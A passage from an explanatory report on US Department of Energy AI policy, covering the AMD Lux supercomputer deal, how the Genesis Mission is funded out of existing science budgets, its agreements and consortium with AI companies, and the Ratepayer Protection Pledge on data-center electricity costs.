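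Applicants ask for three to five times the computing time available, so half of Lux in 2026 may be worth more to scientists than all of a similar machine in 2028. If AMD did pay for most of the hardware, the department also got that half cheaply. Equinox is the main evidence against the claim that this arrangement delivers machines quickly, since Argonne does not yet have a working machine from it.

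Without a known competition, it is hard to tell whether the department got a good deal. Another company might have offered Oak Ridge two-thirds of the computing time instead of half. The department may have talked privately with several companies. Working with both AMD and Nvidia kept it from depending on one supplier and fits its policy of keeping the machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne different, but the two companies did not publicly bid against each other for either site.

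AMD gets more from Lux than computing time. Oak Ridge provides the building, the power connection and some of the world's most experienced supercomputer staff. AMD can test its products on a large machine and show them to potential customers there. Scientists at Oak Ridge will also adapt more of their software to AMD's chips, which could give the company an advantage in the laboratory's next competition. Oak Ridge already uses AMD chips in Frontier, so the extra advantage may be small, but a fair valuation of the deal would include it.

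If the department used its other transaction power for Lux and skipped a competition, its written reason should be on file. A Freedom of Information Act request might produce that record and the agreement, perhaps with commercial details removed.

The missing terms matter most when something goes wrong. A supercomputer contract normally lets the buyer withhold payment until the machine passes its acceptance tests. Lux's delay had no publicly known consequence for AMD, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement provided for one. They also don't know who keeps Lux when the partnership ends, or who pays to remove it.

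Some of this information, such as the price AMD charges for its chips, may be confidential for good reason. But Oak Ridge has already published how the two sides divide the computing time on Lux, and the department could publish how they divide the total cost without revealing chip prices.

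## The Genesis Mission: a program built from existing budgets

Half of the computing time on Lux goes to the Genesis Mission, which did not exist when the Department of Energy announced the machine. President Trump created the mission about a month later, on November 24, 2025, in Executive Order 14363. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Federal officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

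Congress had not voted any money for a program of that name. The department has paid for the mission mainly from its existing budgets, and some physicists say the money is coming out of their grants.

### The platform and its deadlines

Trump told the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". It would link the department's supercomputers and secure cloud computing to scientific datasets, to AI models trained on them, and to robotic laboratories where AI directs the experiments. The main deadlines ran from the date of the order:

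- within 60 days (January 23, 2026), a list of at least 20 scientific and technical challenges of national importance, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors;
- within 90 days (February 22), an inventory of the computing, storage and networks available for the mission, including what companies could offer;
- within 120 days (March 24), a first set of data and models, and a secure plan for adding more from other agencies, universities and companies;
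- within 270 days (August 21), a first demonstration of the platform on at least one of the challenges.

Most of this is planning. The text published by the White House (2025) only required the secretary to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, "subject to available appropriations". Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist who has followed Lux, notes that Trump told the department to identify computers, not to buy them.

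Sokhansanj and Arnold write in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025) that only the Department of Energy received specific duties. They expected other agencies' cooperation to depend on Congress adding or redirecting money.

The department published a list of 26 challenges on February 12, 2026. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department had also unveiled its platform by the mission's first anniversary.

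### What Congress had already provided

Congress had approved $265 million for closely related work in July 2025, more than four months before the order. Section 50404 of that year's large budget law gave the Department of Energy $150 million, available through September 2026, for "transformational artificial intelligence models". The department was to work with companies and universities to prepare scientific data and develop "self-improving" models, which could help design efficient chips or new energy technologies. Congress provided another $115 million for AI at NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency.

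Trump did not mention section 50404 in his order, but the first tasks he set resemble the section's provisions. Representative Brian Babin, who chaired the House Science Committee, credited the law with "helping to kickstart Genesis" (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

The $265 million was new money, and Congress had chosen its purpose. But the department could have spent it on the same work without the order.

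### The $320 million of December 2025

On December 10, 2025, the department announced more than $320 million in awards for the mission. That was 16 days after the order, far too little time to invite proposals, review them and choose winners. Zhang found that some of the awards had opened to applicants in 2024.

Lockwood lists four of the largest lines:

| Line | Amount | Does it predate the mission? |
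|---|---|---|
| American Science Cloud, which will host data and AI models for researchers | $40 million | Probably; it fits section 50404 and the awards came within 16 days |
| Transformational AI Models Consortium, which will build self-improving models | $30 million | Probably, for the same reasons |
| SciDAC, which pairs computing specialists with other scientists | $79 million | Yes; the program began in 2001 |
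| DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego | $16 million | Yes; it has run since the 1980s |
| Everything else | About $155 million | Some of it |

At least $95 million of the $320 million went to decades-old programs, though some of the SciDAC money may pay for AI research that nobody would have funded otherwise.

The department said the $320 million came from the 2025 budget law "and other DOE appropriations", according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Even if the department put all $150 million from section 50404 into these awards, it still needed at least $170 million from elsewhere. NNSA's $115 million is an unlikely source, because the agency had only just begun asking companies and researchers for ideas on AI, so most of the $170 million probably came from the department's ordinary budget.

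### The $293 million competition

The first competition created for the mission opened on March 17, 2026, with $293.76 million on offer. Applicants proposed ways to use AI on 21 of the department's 26 challenges. They had six weeks to apply for a Phase I award or give notice that they would seek a Phase II award. Phase I awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 and last six to nine months. Phase II awards are worth $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

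These awards have much more legal force than the order behind them. The department planned to make them as other transaction agreements, which bind both sides. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog, sets out the main terms:

- A company must pay at least 20 percent of the cost of research and 50 percent of the cost of demonstrating or commercializing a product.
- The department either pays a fixed price as the team reaches milestones or reimburses its costs, much as it would under a grant.
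- Products that use an invention from the project must be made substantially in the United States, unless the department agrees otherwise.

So a company that takes on $1 million of research in one of these projects has to cover at least $200,000 of it. If it misses a milestone in a fixed-price agreement, the department can withhold the payment.

On July 22 the department chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest award is $60 million over three years for AI in nuclear energy. In October the department added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

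The awards now exceed the amount offered in March. In July the department said it was contributing more than $250 million to them, and adding October's $159 million brings the total to at least $409 million. The most likely explanation is that the department is counting all three years of the larger awards and expects to pay for the later years from budgets Congress has not yet passed.

As Lockwood understands it, the $293 million came out of the research budgets of the department's science programs, which then had to compete to get it back. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) similarly reports that the department redirected about 10 percent of the Office of Science's research budgets. If that office supplied the full $293 million, its research budgets would total about $2.9 billion, which is plausible because much of the office's $8.4 billion is for large facilities. But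 five other offices joined the competition and may have paid for part of it.

Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, told Axios that the department received about two and a half times as many applications as its previous record for a funding opportunity (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). Scientists were clearly willing to use AI, but some may also have applied because their usual grants were shrinking.

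### The claim of more than $5 billion

On the day of the July awards, the White House announced that over 15 agencies would together commit more than $5 billion to the mission. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities among the agencies' contributions, but does not divide the total by agency or year.

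Officials gave some of the parts separately, as AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reported:

- The Defense Department was "on track" to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.
- The Energy Department was putting in over $250 million.
- NASA's administrator estimated over $100 million across the next few years.

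These come to $1.85 billion, leaving more than $3 billion unexplained. The rest could include new money, programs that agencies were already running, and a value placed on existing data, such as the health records and genetic data that the Department of Veterans Affairs is contributing. The Defense Department's $1.3 billion was also only planned at that point, because Congress had not passed the 2027 budget.

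Companies' gifts of computing and software under their memoranda with the department are separate from the federal total.

| Announcement | New money | Existing money | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget law: $265 million | All of it, though it predates the mission | None | None |
| December 2025 awards: $320 million | At most $150 million, all of it from the budget law | Probably at least $170 million | The exact split |
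| March 2026 competition: $293 million | None known | Most or all of it, by Lockwood's account | Each office's share |
| July 2026 federal commitments: over $5 billion | Unknown | At least part of the Energy Department's $250 million | Most of the total |
| October 2026 awards: $159 million | Unknown | Unknown | How much belongs to the March competition |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

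### The dispute over physics grants

Congress gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion for fiscal 2026, $160 million more than in 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. It rejected a $1.1 billion cut that Trump wanted. Yet nuclear physicists wrote in a petition, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, that the department expected to cut most research budgets in their field by a third that year.

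The petitioners gave two causes. Congress had asked the department to prioritize running nuclear physics facilities, and they thought officials had interpreted this in a way that left too little for research. Congress had also provided no dedicated money for Genesis, so they believed the department was funding it from existing programs. They supported using AI in their work and keeping the facilities running, but pointed out that the facilities need physicists.

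*High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*, a presentation by the department official in charge (Rameika, 2026), reports that the nuclear physics program received $866 million for 2026. Facilities took 57 percent and construction 20 percent, which left only 23 percent, or about $199 million, for research. Contributing 10 percent of that to Genesis would take away about $20 million. The scientists who lost it would have few other places to apply, because the department supplies more than 95 percent of the country's nuclear physics funding.

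The only published estimate that separates the Genesis cut from the other cuts comes from Granted AI (2026), a vendor's blog that gives no source for its numbers. It puts nuclear physics research at about $196 million after an 18 percent cut, before a further 10 percent went to Genesis. Research funding would then have fallen by about a quarter, from about $239 million to $176 million. Genesis would account for roughly $20 million of the $63 million loss, and facilities and other priorities for the rest. The $196 million is close to the department's own figure, but the split between Genesis and the other causes needs better evidence.

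Particle physics had $431 million for research, so a 10 percent contribution would be about $43 million. In March, the department announced that it would merge its nuclear and particle physics programs. Cho (2026) interviewed physicists for the Science article *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers*, and all of them expected their programs to lose money to Genesis. Some also saw a practical reason for the merger, since the department had lost many of its staff.

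Gil discussed concerns about the rest of the department's science research budget in AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), an interview published on November 20. Department officials had earlier said the money might return to the same fields through Genesis awards.

Some of the Genesis Mission's large October awards involve particle physics. MIT leads one that uses AI to speed up calculations in fundamental particle physics. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads another on designing and running particle accelerators, and Fermilab, the main American particle physics laboratory, leads a third on microchips for extreme conditions. The Department of Energy's list of challenges also includes "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos".

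But the money can return to a field without reaching the researchers who lost it. A theorist whose grant is ending may have no use for AI, or no company or national laboratory to work with. A Phase I award also lasts less than a year, while a doctoral student needs support for several years. The department could settle the dispute by publishing what each program contributed to Genesis and what researchers in its field received from it.

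Gil can also defend the shift on its merits. He told Congress in December 2025 that AI could speed up some scientific work by a factor of 100 or more, and that the country must not let an adversary achieve this first. If he is right, moving a tenth of research money toward AI is a modest step, and waiting a year for a separate appropriation would have lost valuable time. Setting priorities within a budget is also an ordinary part of an under secretary's job.

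### When the department must tell Congress

Whether Congress had to be notified of the shift depends on where the money went. Nuclear physics, particle physics and scientific computing all draw on one account, called Science, so moving money among them is reprogramming. Moving it to an office with its own account is a transfer.

For years the department's annual appropriations acts have required 30 days' notice to the appropriations committees before a reprogramming changes a program's funding by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less. They have also barred the department from using reprogramming to create a new program. The $20 million from nuclear physics could have gone three ways:

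1. **The nuclear physics program awards it to teams that use AI on nuclear physics.** The money stays in the program, so this is not a reprogramming and the notice rule does not apply.
2. **The department gives it to the scientific computing program to run a new supercomputer.** This is a reprogramming four times the size of the $5 million threshold, so the committees must hear about it first.
3. **The department gives it to the Office of Nuclear Energy for AI in reactor design.** That office has a separate account, so this is a transfer and is unlawful without a statute that allows it.

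The first route probably covers much of the physics money, because the department could tell each program to spend part of its own budget on AI. That approach also helps explain why the department could start Genesis without a budget line. The mission is easier to defend as a theme across existing programs than it would be as a new program.

Agencies send reprogramming notices to the committees, which do not routinely publish them, so outsiders usually cannot tell which route officials took. The committees cannot legally veto a reprogramming, but agencies usually respect their objections because the same committees write next year's budget.

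Congress often puts its more detailed wishes in an explanatory statement that accompanies the act. The Congressional Research Service notes that energy appropriations acts only sometimes incorporate these statements. If an act does not incorporate the statement, an agency that ignores it risks angering the committees but does not break the law.

A similar dispute at the National Science Foundation involves a more specific instruction from Congress. The foundation cut hundreds of program budgets in 2026, and unnamed sources suspected that it wanted the money for a new $1.5 billion initiative, according to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*. Congress had limited how far the foundation could cut any of its main divisions, and the foundation appeared to be defying that limit. Nuclear physicists cannot cite a comparable limit. The instruction they dispute, about running facilities,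 may even support part of the department's decision.

### The request for 2027

For fiscal 2027, the department requested a separate budget of $1.2 billion for an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would also pay for the new supercomputers. It had announced the office on November 20, 2025, four days before Trump's order. Observers told Cho at the time that the Office of Science might shrink as a result.

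The budget request supported them. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* sought $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.1 billion less than in 2026. The proposed cut was almost as large as the new office's $1.2 billion budget. Total funding for the offices under Gil would have risen by $116 million to $8.38 billion, according to House Science Committee staff. Even if the $1.2 billion came from unspent hydrogen money, the request would have shifted the department's research from basic science toward AI.

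Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the March competition was "a good thing to do". But he said the mission could not replace the work of the National Science Foundation, which the administration was proposing to cut by 55 percent.

Both chambers rejected the department's request for $1.2 billion for the new office, Wilkinson reports. The House bill would instead give the Office of Science $8.525 billion and increase support for AI within it, including Genesis, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed capping Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million, less than 40 percent of the request for the new office alone.

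The committee put the ceiling in its draft explanatory statement, so the ceiling's legal force would depend on whether the final act incorporates that statement. If it does, Congress will have limited Genesis spending for the first time. Otherwise, the department could treat the figure as strong but nonbinding guidance.

Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the mission. He called it a "decade-long endeavor" that could not succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopted it. He also wants a bipartisan law establishing the mission, since a later president could revoke the order. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that Congress first require clear goals and then support the mission.

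The department is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. Congress must pass a 2027 budget or another stopgap by then. Under another stopgap, Genesis would still depend on the budgets of the department's existing programs.

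## The Genesis Mission's agreements with AI companies

The Genesis Mission has no budget of its own, so it has relied on companies for some of its software and computing power. On December 18, 2025, just over three weeks after Trump created the mission, the Department of Energy announced that 24 organizations had signed memoranda of understanding (MOUs). By October 2026, 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits.

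In return, companies may get access to the department's scientific data, researchers and laboratories. The public knows the signers' names and the headline sums, but little about the terms.

### The 24 signers

Most of the signers were large technology companies:

- developers of AI models: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- makers of chips and computers: AMD, Cerebras, Dell, Groq, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and Nvidia;
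- cloud and data center companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Armada, CoreWeave and Oracle;
- consulting and data companies: Accenture, DrivenData and Palantir;
- start-ups that apply AI to science and engineering: Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus and Radical AI;
- XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions.

According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each organization that signed had either answered a request for information or already had a project with the department or its laboratories. The department did not hold a competition. Two of the requests for information stayed open into January 2026, so other companies could still respond.

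By mid-2026 the Department of Energy listed 66 partner organizations on its website, without saying which had signed memoranda. Anthropic was the only one of the original 24 missing from the list, and the department gave no reason there. Yet Anthropic was among the companies that pledged support in October. The omission could have been a clerical error, or the company's status could have changed temporarily. Outsiders could have checked if the department had published the memorandum and its end date.

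### What the signers agreed to

Kratsios, the White House science official, called the memoranda "24 new research partnerships". The department more modestly described the signers as "interested in collaborating". Collins (2025), in *Google, Oracle, Accenture, 21 Other Organizations Sign AI Agreements With DOE*, reported that Oracle said its agreement was non-binding. If the other memoranda are similar, they do not oblige the department or any signer to do anything.

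The memorandums are not all identical, however. Radical AI runs a laboratory where AI and robots propose experiments, carry them out and learn from the results. Its chief executive, Joseph Krause, said the company "went back and forth" to adapt its memorandum to this expertise, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. The start-up had no active project with the department, so even a newcomer could negotiate its wording. Anyone who obtained one memorandum therefore could not assume that the other 23 had the same terms.

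Some companies said publicly what they would contribute. Accenture said it would provide platform design, data preparation and automation tools, though Collins does not report whether it planned to charge for them. Google offered Gemini for Government, its AI service for agencies, and a research assistant called AI co-scientist. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company wanted more researchers at the national laboratories to use its models alongside their existing tools. OpenAI and AWS were already working with some of those laboratories, so the memorandum may have added little for them.

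The department named the signers but did not publish the memoranda with its announcement. It is unclear whether the department has since released copies in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

### The consortium and the route to a binding agreement

In February 2026 the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring companies, laboratories and universities together. TechWerx, a group run by the research institute RTI International, administers the consortium, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). RTI operates TechWerx under a partnership intermediary agreement, in which an agency pays an outside organization to help it find and work with companies. The Freedom of Information Act generally does not cover RTI's own files, so a requester would depend on the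 records the department holds.

By July 2026 the consortium had 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies as members, along with all 17 national laboratories and five nuclear weapons sites. Members "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens, expertise or other in-kind support, according to slides in Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026). Tokens are small units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use of their models. Contributions can be modest, and the publisher Wiley is sending members of its AI and data staff to working groups, according to Research Information's *Wiley joins US Department of Energy’s Genesis Mission Consortium*.

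A company that wants a binding agreement with federal money would typically go through these steps:

1. It contacts the mission's partnerships team, where a rotating council of six people from the national laboratories assesses what it can offer. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Public-Private Partnerships Team* (2026) describes this council as the company's single point of contact.
2. It joins one of the consortium's working groups, which cover AI models, data, computing and robotics. The groups help members find partners for what RTI International calls "future project agreements".
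3. It applies for funding as part of a team. In the $293 million competition of March 2026, teams seeking the larger awards had to include an industry partner.
4. If the team wins, its lead organization signs an other transaction agreement with the department. The team's members also sign a project agreement with each other, normally within 30 days.

A company that does not need federal money could instead sign a CRADA with a laboratory. Public descriptions of the consortium mention no requirement that members go beyond the working groups, and the department tells anyone interested to respond to funding calls. Signing a memorandum therefore does not seem to guarantee an award or to be required for one.

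### Who owns the results

The Department of Energy posted sample agreements for the competition's winners in July 2026. Under its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), team members divide most of the intellectual property among themselves in the project agreement. They must settle who has rights to any AI model they develop, including its weights, and to the prompts and outputs.

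The agreement between the department and the lead organization has two options for patents and two for data. One patent option is the standard federal clause, under which an organization can normally keep its inventions while the government gets a license to use them. The data options are called "open" and "proprietary". A team that delivers a model must certify that it has enough rights in the underlying data and software for the model to run on the American Science Cloud, the mission's shared computing service.

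The lead organization must give the department a copy of the project agreement, but it may black out business-sensitive parts that officials do not need for checking compliance. Officials therefore may not see all the terms between a company and its partners. A national laboratory on the team would still know its own terms, and the department encourages teams to use its templates.

Ownership is harder to determine before a team has an award. Suppose that during a working group meeting, engineers from two companies and a laboratory work out a better way to label reactor data. The consortium's membership terms may cover the idea, but neither the department nor RTI explained in their launch announcements who would own it.

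### The $2.4 billion in tools and credits

Companies' pledges grew quickly during 2026. On July 22 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that the White House announced $2.4 billion from 11 partners on October 8.

| Contributor | Amount pledged in October 2026 | Share of the total |
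|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Eight others, including Anthropic and Google | About $700 million together | 29% |

It is unclear whether the $2.4 billion includes July's $800 million. For example, Google pledged $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits in July, according to Google Cloud (2026). That amount could be part of both totals. Nvidia and AMD are also investing in the shared supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, and Wilkinson does not report whether their pledges include that equipment.

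Wilkinson also does not say what period the $2.4 billion covers or how it was valued, and both make a large difference. The total would be $800 million a year over three years but $480 million a year over five.

As for valuation, suppose a company pledges $100 million of computing time at its list price:

- If supplying the time costs the company 40 percent of the list price, its real contribution is $40 million.
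- If a large customer would normally get a 30 percent discount, the laboratories save $70 million.
- If the laboratories use only half of the time, the company spends about $20 million and they save $35 million.

All three percentages are assumptions. If they are right, a pledge valued at $100 million in a press release could appear as $20 million in the company's accounts, and the full $2.4 billion would cost the companies between $480 million and $960 million.

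Even the lower figure would exceed the $409 million or more that the department has awarded through the March competition and its October additions. The list price hardly matters to a scientist who could not otherwise afford the best AI models. But credits cannot pay a doctoral student or a laboratory's electricity bill, so they are a poor substitute for the research grants that physicists say they have lost to Genesis.

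Valuation also affects the binding awards, where in-kind contributions count toward a company's share of the cost. If the department accepts computing time at list price, a company that has to cover $200,000 might spend only $80,000 to provide it. The model agreements require contributions that the department can verify, and they apply federal cost rules unless the parties agree otherwise. The department's public descriptions of the consortium include no comparable rule for the $2.4 billion.

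In July the department listed "direct funding" among members' contributions, alongside computing and expertise. Outside a CRADA, the department would normally have to send cash contributions to the Treasury, so they raise a legal question that free software does not. If RTI held the money instead, the department would have to avoid using it for expenses that its own appropriations should cover, because GAO objected to a similar arrangement in the uranium case.

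### How free credits can lead to a purchase

Amazon has published the conditions for its credits. AWS's *Government Accelerator Initiatives* offers up to $50 million in credits for the Genesis Mission between 2026 and 2028, and the same amount each for defense and for federal science agencies. A federal agency gets the credits in three steps:

1. It must already have a contract that allows it to use AWS, either directly or through another company.
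2. It certifies that it has completed certain milestones in moving its work to the cloud or modernizing it.
3. AWS adds the credits to its account the following month.

This is more like a discount for existing customers than a donation. A discount under an existing contract probably avoids the legal problems of accepting a gift, but an agency without such a contract would have to arrange one before it could receive the free credits.

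The agency could also become dependent on Amazon. If it runs $2 million of work a year on credits until the end of 2028, it will need to find $2 million in its 2029 budget or move its data and software to another supplier. Moving can be expensive, especially once scientists rely on one company's tools for their daily work. Other companies may attach different conditions to their credits, or none.

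Companies have been fairly open about their commercial interest. Sengupta, an industry executive quoted by ExecutiveGov, welcomed the mission's approach and expected companies to invest first and then "the revenue will flow". Sengupta also said it was less about money than about building something together. The two motives can coexist, and a company that expects later sales has a good reason to make its contribution useful.

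The department offered some protection when it announced the memoranda, saying that products made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that they should run on different companies' hardware. A model that ran only on Nvidia's chips would not qualify, because a laboratory with AMD machines could not use it.

The promise is plausible because the Department of Energy works with rival chip companies and plans open interfaces that let partners connect their own data, models and computers. The department has also announced open-weight science models with industry partners. Anyone can download such models and run them on their own machines, so a laboratory could keep using one after a company's credits ran out.

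But the department made the promise in a press release, with no test of whether it is kept and no penalty for breaking it. The promise also covers only the mission's products. A laboratory could build software that runs anywhere and still keep its data in one company's cloud, or rely on a model that only one company sells.

### Access to scientific data

The Department of Energy's data may be worth more to some companies than any award. Its national laboratories hold results from particle accelerators, reactors and nuclear weapons research that no company could reproduce. The Institute for Progress lists access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure as the benefits of consortium membership. It supports the partnerships if they let publicly funded scientists use private resources and learn from industry, but warns against "simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise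 to industry".

At a House Science Committee hearing on December 10, 2025, eight days before the department announced the memoranda, Gil said it would restrict access to each AI model as it would the data used to train it, because "we know that models represent data," MeriTalk reports. The department could share a model trained only on public scientific data, but it would not let private companies take one that incorporated classified information. The mission would also use many specialized models instead of one general system, to keep sensitive data from spreading between fields.

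This is a sensible principle, because people can sometimes extract training data from a model. The model agreements are consistent with it, since they are for unclassified research that the team can publish, and award winners get no access to classified information. Teams working with a national laboratory may also need a data use agreement, and winners apply separately for access to the mission's platform.

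The difficult cases involve data that is neither public nor classified. Unpublished reactor measurements, for example, may not be secret, but they could give one nuclear company an advantage over its competitors. Gil said the department would not let a partner's confidential data reach anyone who should not have it. He did not say who decides which companies may use the government's own unpublished data, or whether they pay for it.

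Data can also reach a company through everyday use of its products. A scientist who asks a commercial model to analyze an unpublished experiment sends some of the results to the company's servers. Under an award, the project agreement should cover these prompts. When a laboratory uses free credits outside an award, protection of the data depends on the laboratory's contract with the supplier or on the supplier's terms of service.

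The mission involves more data than it did when Gil testified, because the White House has since brought in other agencies. Health and genetic records from the Department of Veterans Affairs raise patient privacy questions that reactor measurements do not. IFP recommends building systems that give each user access to only part of a dataset or model, so several organizations can work together without seeing all of one another's sensitive material.

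### Conflicts of interest

Companies in the consortium can help shape decisions that affect their own sales. One working group covers the development and validation of AI models, and its members may include companies that sell those models. Another covers data standards, which could favor one company's software. The department needs the companies' expertise because private companies hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI. It could reduce the risk that they favor their own products by publishing the groups' members and recommendations.

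The laboratories have interests too. Their staff assess new partners, while their researchers may benefit from a partner's free computing or apply for an award with that partner.

For the March competition, the department openly asked for volunteers to review proposals, which Lockwood calls highly unusual. He thinks so many researchers had joined proposals that most of the usual reviewers had a conflict of interest.

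The government owns shares in Intel, one of the 24 signers, and has planned to take shares in xLight, which was on the mid-2026 partner list. A large order from the department could therefore raise the value of another agency's investment.

Binding awards have clearer safeguards. The lead organization must have a policy on personal and organizational conflicts of interest, disclose any that arise, and work with the department on a plan to manage them. Under the cost-reimbursement version of the agreement, the department's inspector general and GAO can also examine records relevant to the research. A company that has only signed a memorandum may have agreed to similar rules, but the public cannot check without seeing the memorandum's text.

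### Room for smaller firms

At the December 2025 hearing, Representatives Bill Foster and April McClain Delaney, both Democrats, urged Gil to make sure the mission's partnerships did not go to only a select group of companies, and Gil agreed.

The growth of the partner list supports him. By mid-2026 it included recyclers of critical materials, makers of magnets and several small AI companies, as well as large firms such as Siemens and Deloitte. TechWerx worked with start-ups and small businesses before it took on the consortium. Large teams must also include an industry partner, which gives universities and laboratories a reason to look for companies. More companies took part in the first 278 projects than any other type of organization, according to Wilkinson, although companies led only 19 of them.

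The largest companies have a financial advantage that is not apparent from the partner list. Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI made 71 percent of October's pledges, and a start-up cannot afford to give away $200 million of computing to introduce scientists to its products. Once a laboratory has free access to a large company's model, a smaller rival has to persuade the laboratory to pay for an alternative.

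Foster and McClain Delaney's concern is therefore only partly about who can sign a memorandum. The department could address the rest by publishing how much of each company's credits the laboratories use and by holding competitions when the free periods end. Smaller firms would then at least know when they could bid.

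## The pledge that AI companies will pay for their data centers' power

On March 4, 2026, seven AI companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to stop their data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. Ratepayers are the households and businesses that buy electricity from a utility. The first signers were OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and xAI. Trump had announced the pledge eight days earlier in his State of the Union address. It could affect far more people than the free computing that companies pledged to the Genesis Mission, which would mainly help scientists.

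The pledge is voluntary, and the government published its full text, which it did not do for the Genesis memoranda. Trump declared the pledge national policy in a proclamation printed in the Federal Register, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). He wrote that the companies "guarantee" that their data centers will not increase household electricity costs. In the pledge, the companies "agree to protect American consumers from price hikes" but do not use the word "guarantee". Trump did not assign any agency to enforce the pledge.

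### The five promises

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five numbered promises, each with a short explanation:

| What the companies promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and pay its full cost | When the new supply must start; which existing plants count as "otherwise additive" |
| Pay for the power lines and other delivery equipment their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs" | How much is adequate; who decides which upgrades a data center caused |
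| Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power | How many years the payments last |
| Hire and train local workers | How many workers, or how much money |
| Work with grid operators and offer backup generators during shortages "whenever possible" | Who judges what is possible |

The pledge has no deadlines, reporting requirements or penalties. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, a collection of statements, Kratsios, the White House science official, nevertheless said the signers were "making themselves accountable" to the president and the public. Only xAI promised a specific amount of power in the collection. Gwynne Shotwell of SpaceX said xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts as the main supply for its supercomputer near Memphis.

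Some supporters like the pledge's lack of detail. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, welcomed the voluntary approach because it lets companies choose between building power plants, paying for grid upgrades and negotiating rates. A single national rule might also work badly because states regulate electricity in very different ways.

### Who sets electricity prices

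The White House obtained the pledge but does not set electricity prices. State utility commissions approve what most private utilities charge households and decide how to divide costs among different types of customers. Cooperatives and city-owned utilities mostly set their own rates.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and transmission between states. In much of the country, regional grid operators run the wholesale markets under rules that FERC approves. The largest operator, PJM, covers 13 states and the District of Columbia. About a third of Americans live in areas without a regional operator.

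The commissions and FERC regulate largely through tariffs. An electricity tariff is a utility's or grid operator's official schedule of rates and terms, not a tax on imports like the one on Nvidia's chips. Once regulators approve it, the utility must follow it and customers must pay its rates. An AI company that wants to pay more than the ordinary rate therefore needs a utility to offer suitable terms and, usually, a commission to approve them.

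None of the March signers could take those steps, but in July the administration added parties that could. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* counted 55 utilities, 106 cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 Republican governors. The administration said the pledge now covered 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure measures how much electricity the signers supply, not how many customers have an enforceable protection.

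### An example: one data center, one plant and one line

Suppose a utility spends $1.8 billion a year on its power plants and lines. Its customers need 9 gigawatts at peak times, and its 1.5 million households account for half of that. A data center's owner then asks for 1 gigawatt, so the utility builds a plant for $2.5 billion and a line for $500 million. Assume that repaying the $3 billion, with interest and a return for investors, costs $300 million a year. Assume also that the owner pays for the fuel the data center uses, so these figures exclude fuel.

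Under ordinary rate rules, the utility adds the new costs to the old ones and divides the total by demand:

($1.8 billion + $0.3 billion) ÷ 10 gigawatts = $210 million per gigawatt

The data center pays $210 million a year, $90 million less than the cost it caused. Other customers pay the difference, and households bear half of it, or $30 each per year.

| | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year | Change per household |
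|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | – | $1.8 billion | – |
| Ordinary rules | $210 million | $1.89 billion | +$30 |
| Company pays the full new cost | $300 million | $1.8 billion | None |
| Ordinary rules, but the data center never opens | Nothing | $2.1 billion | +$100 |
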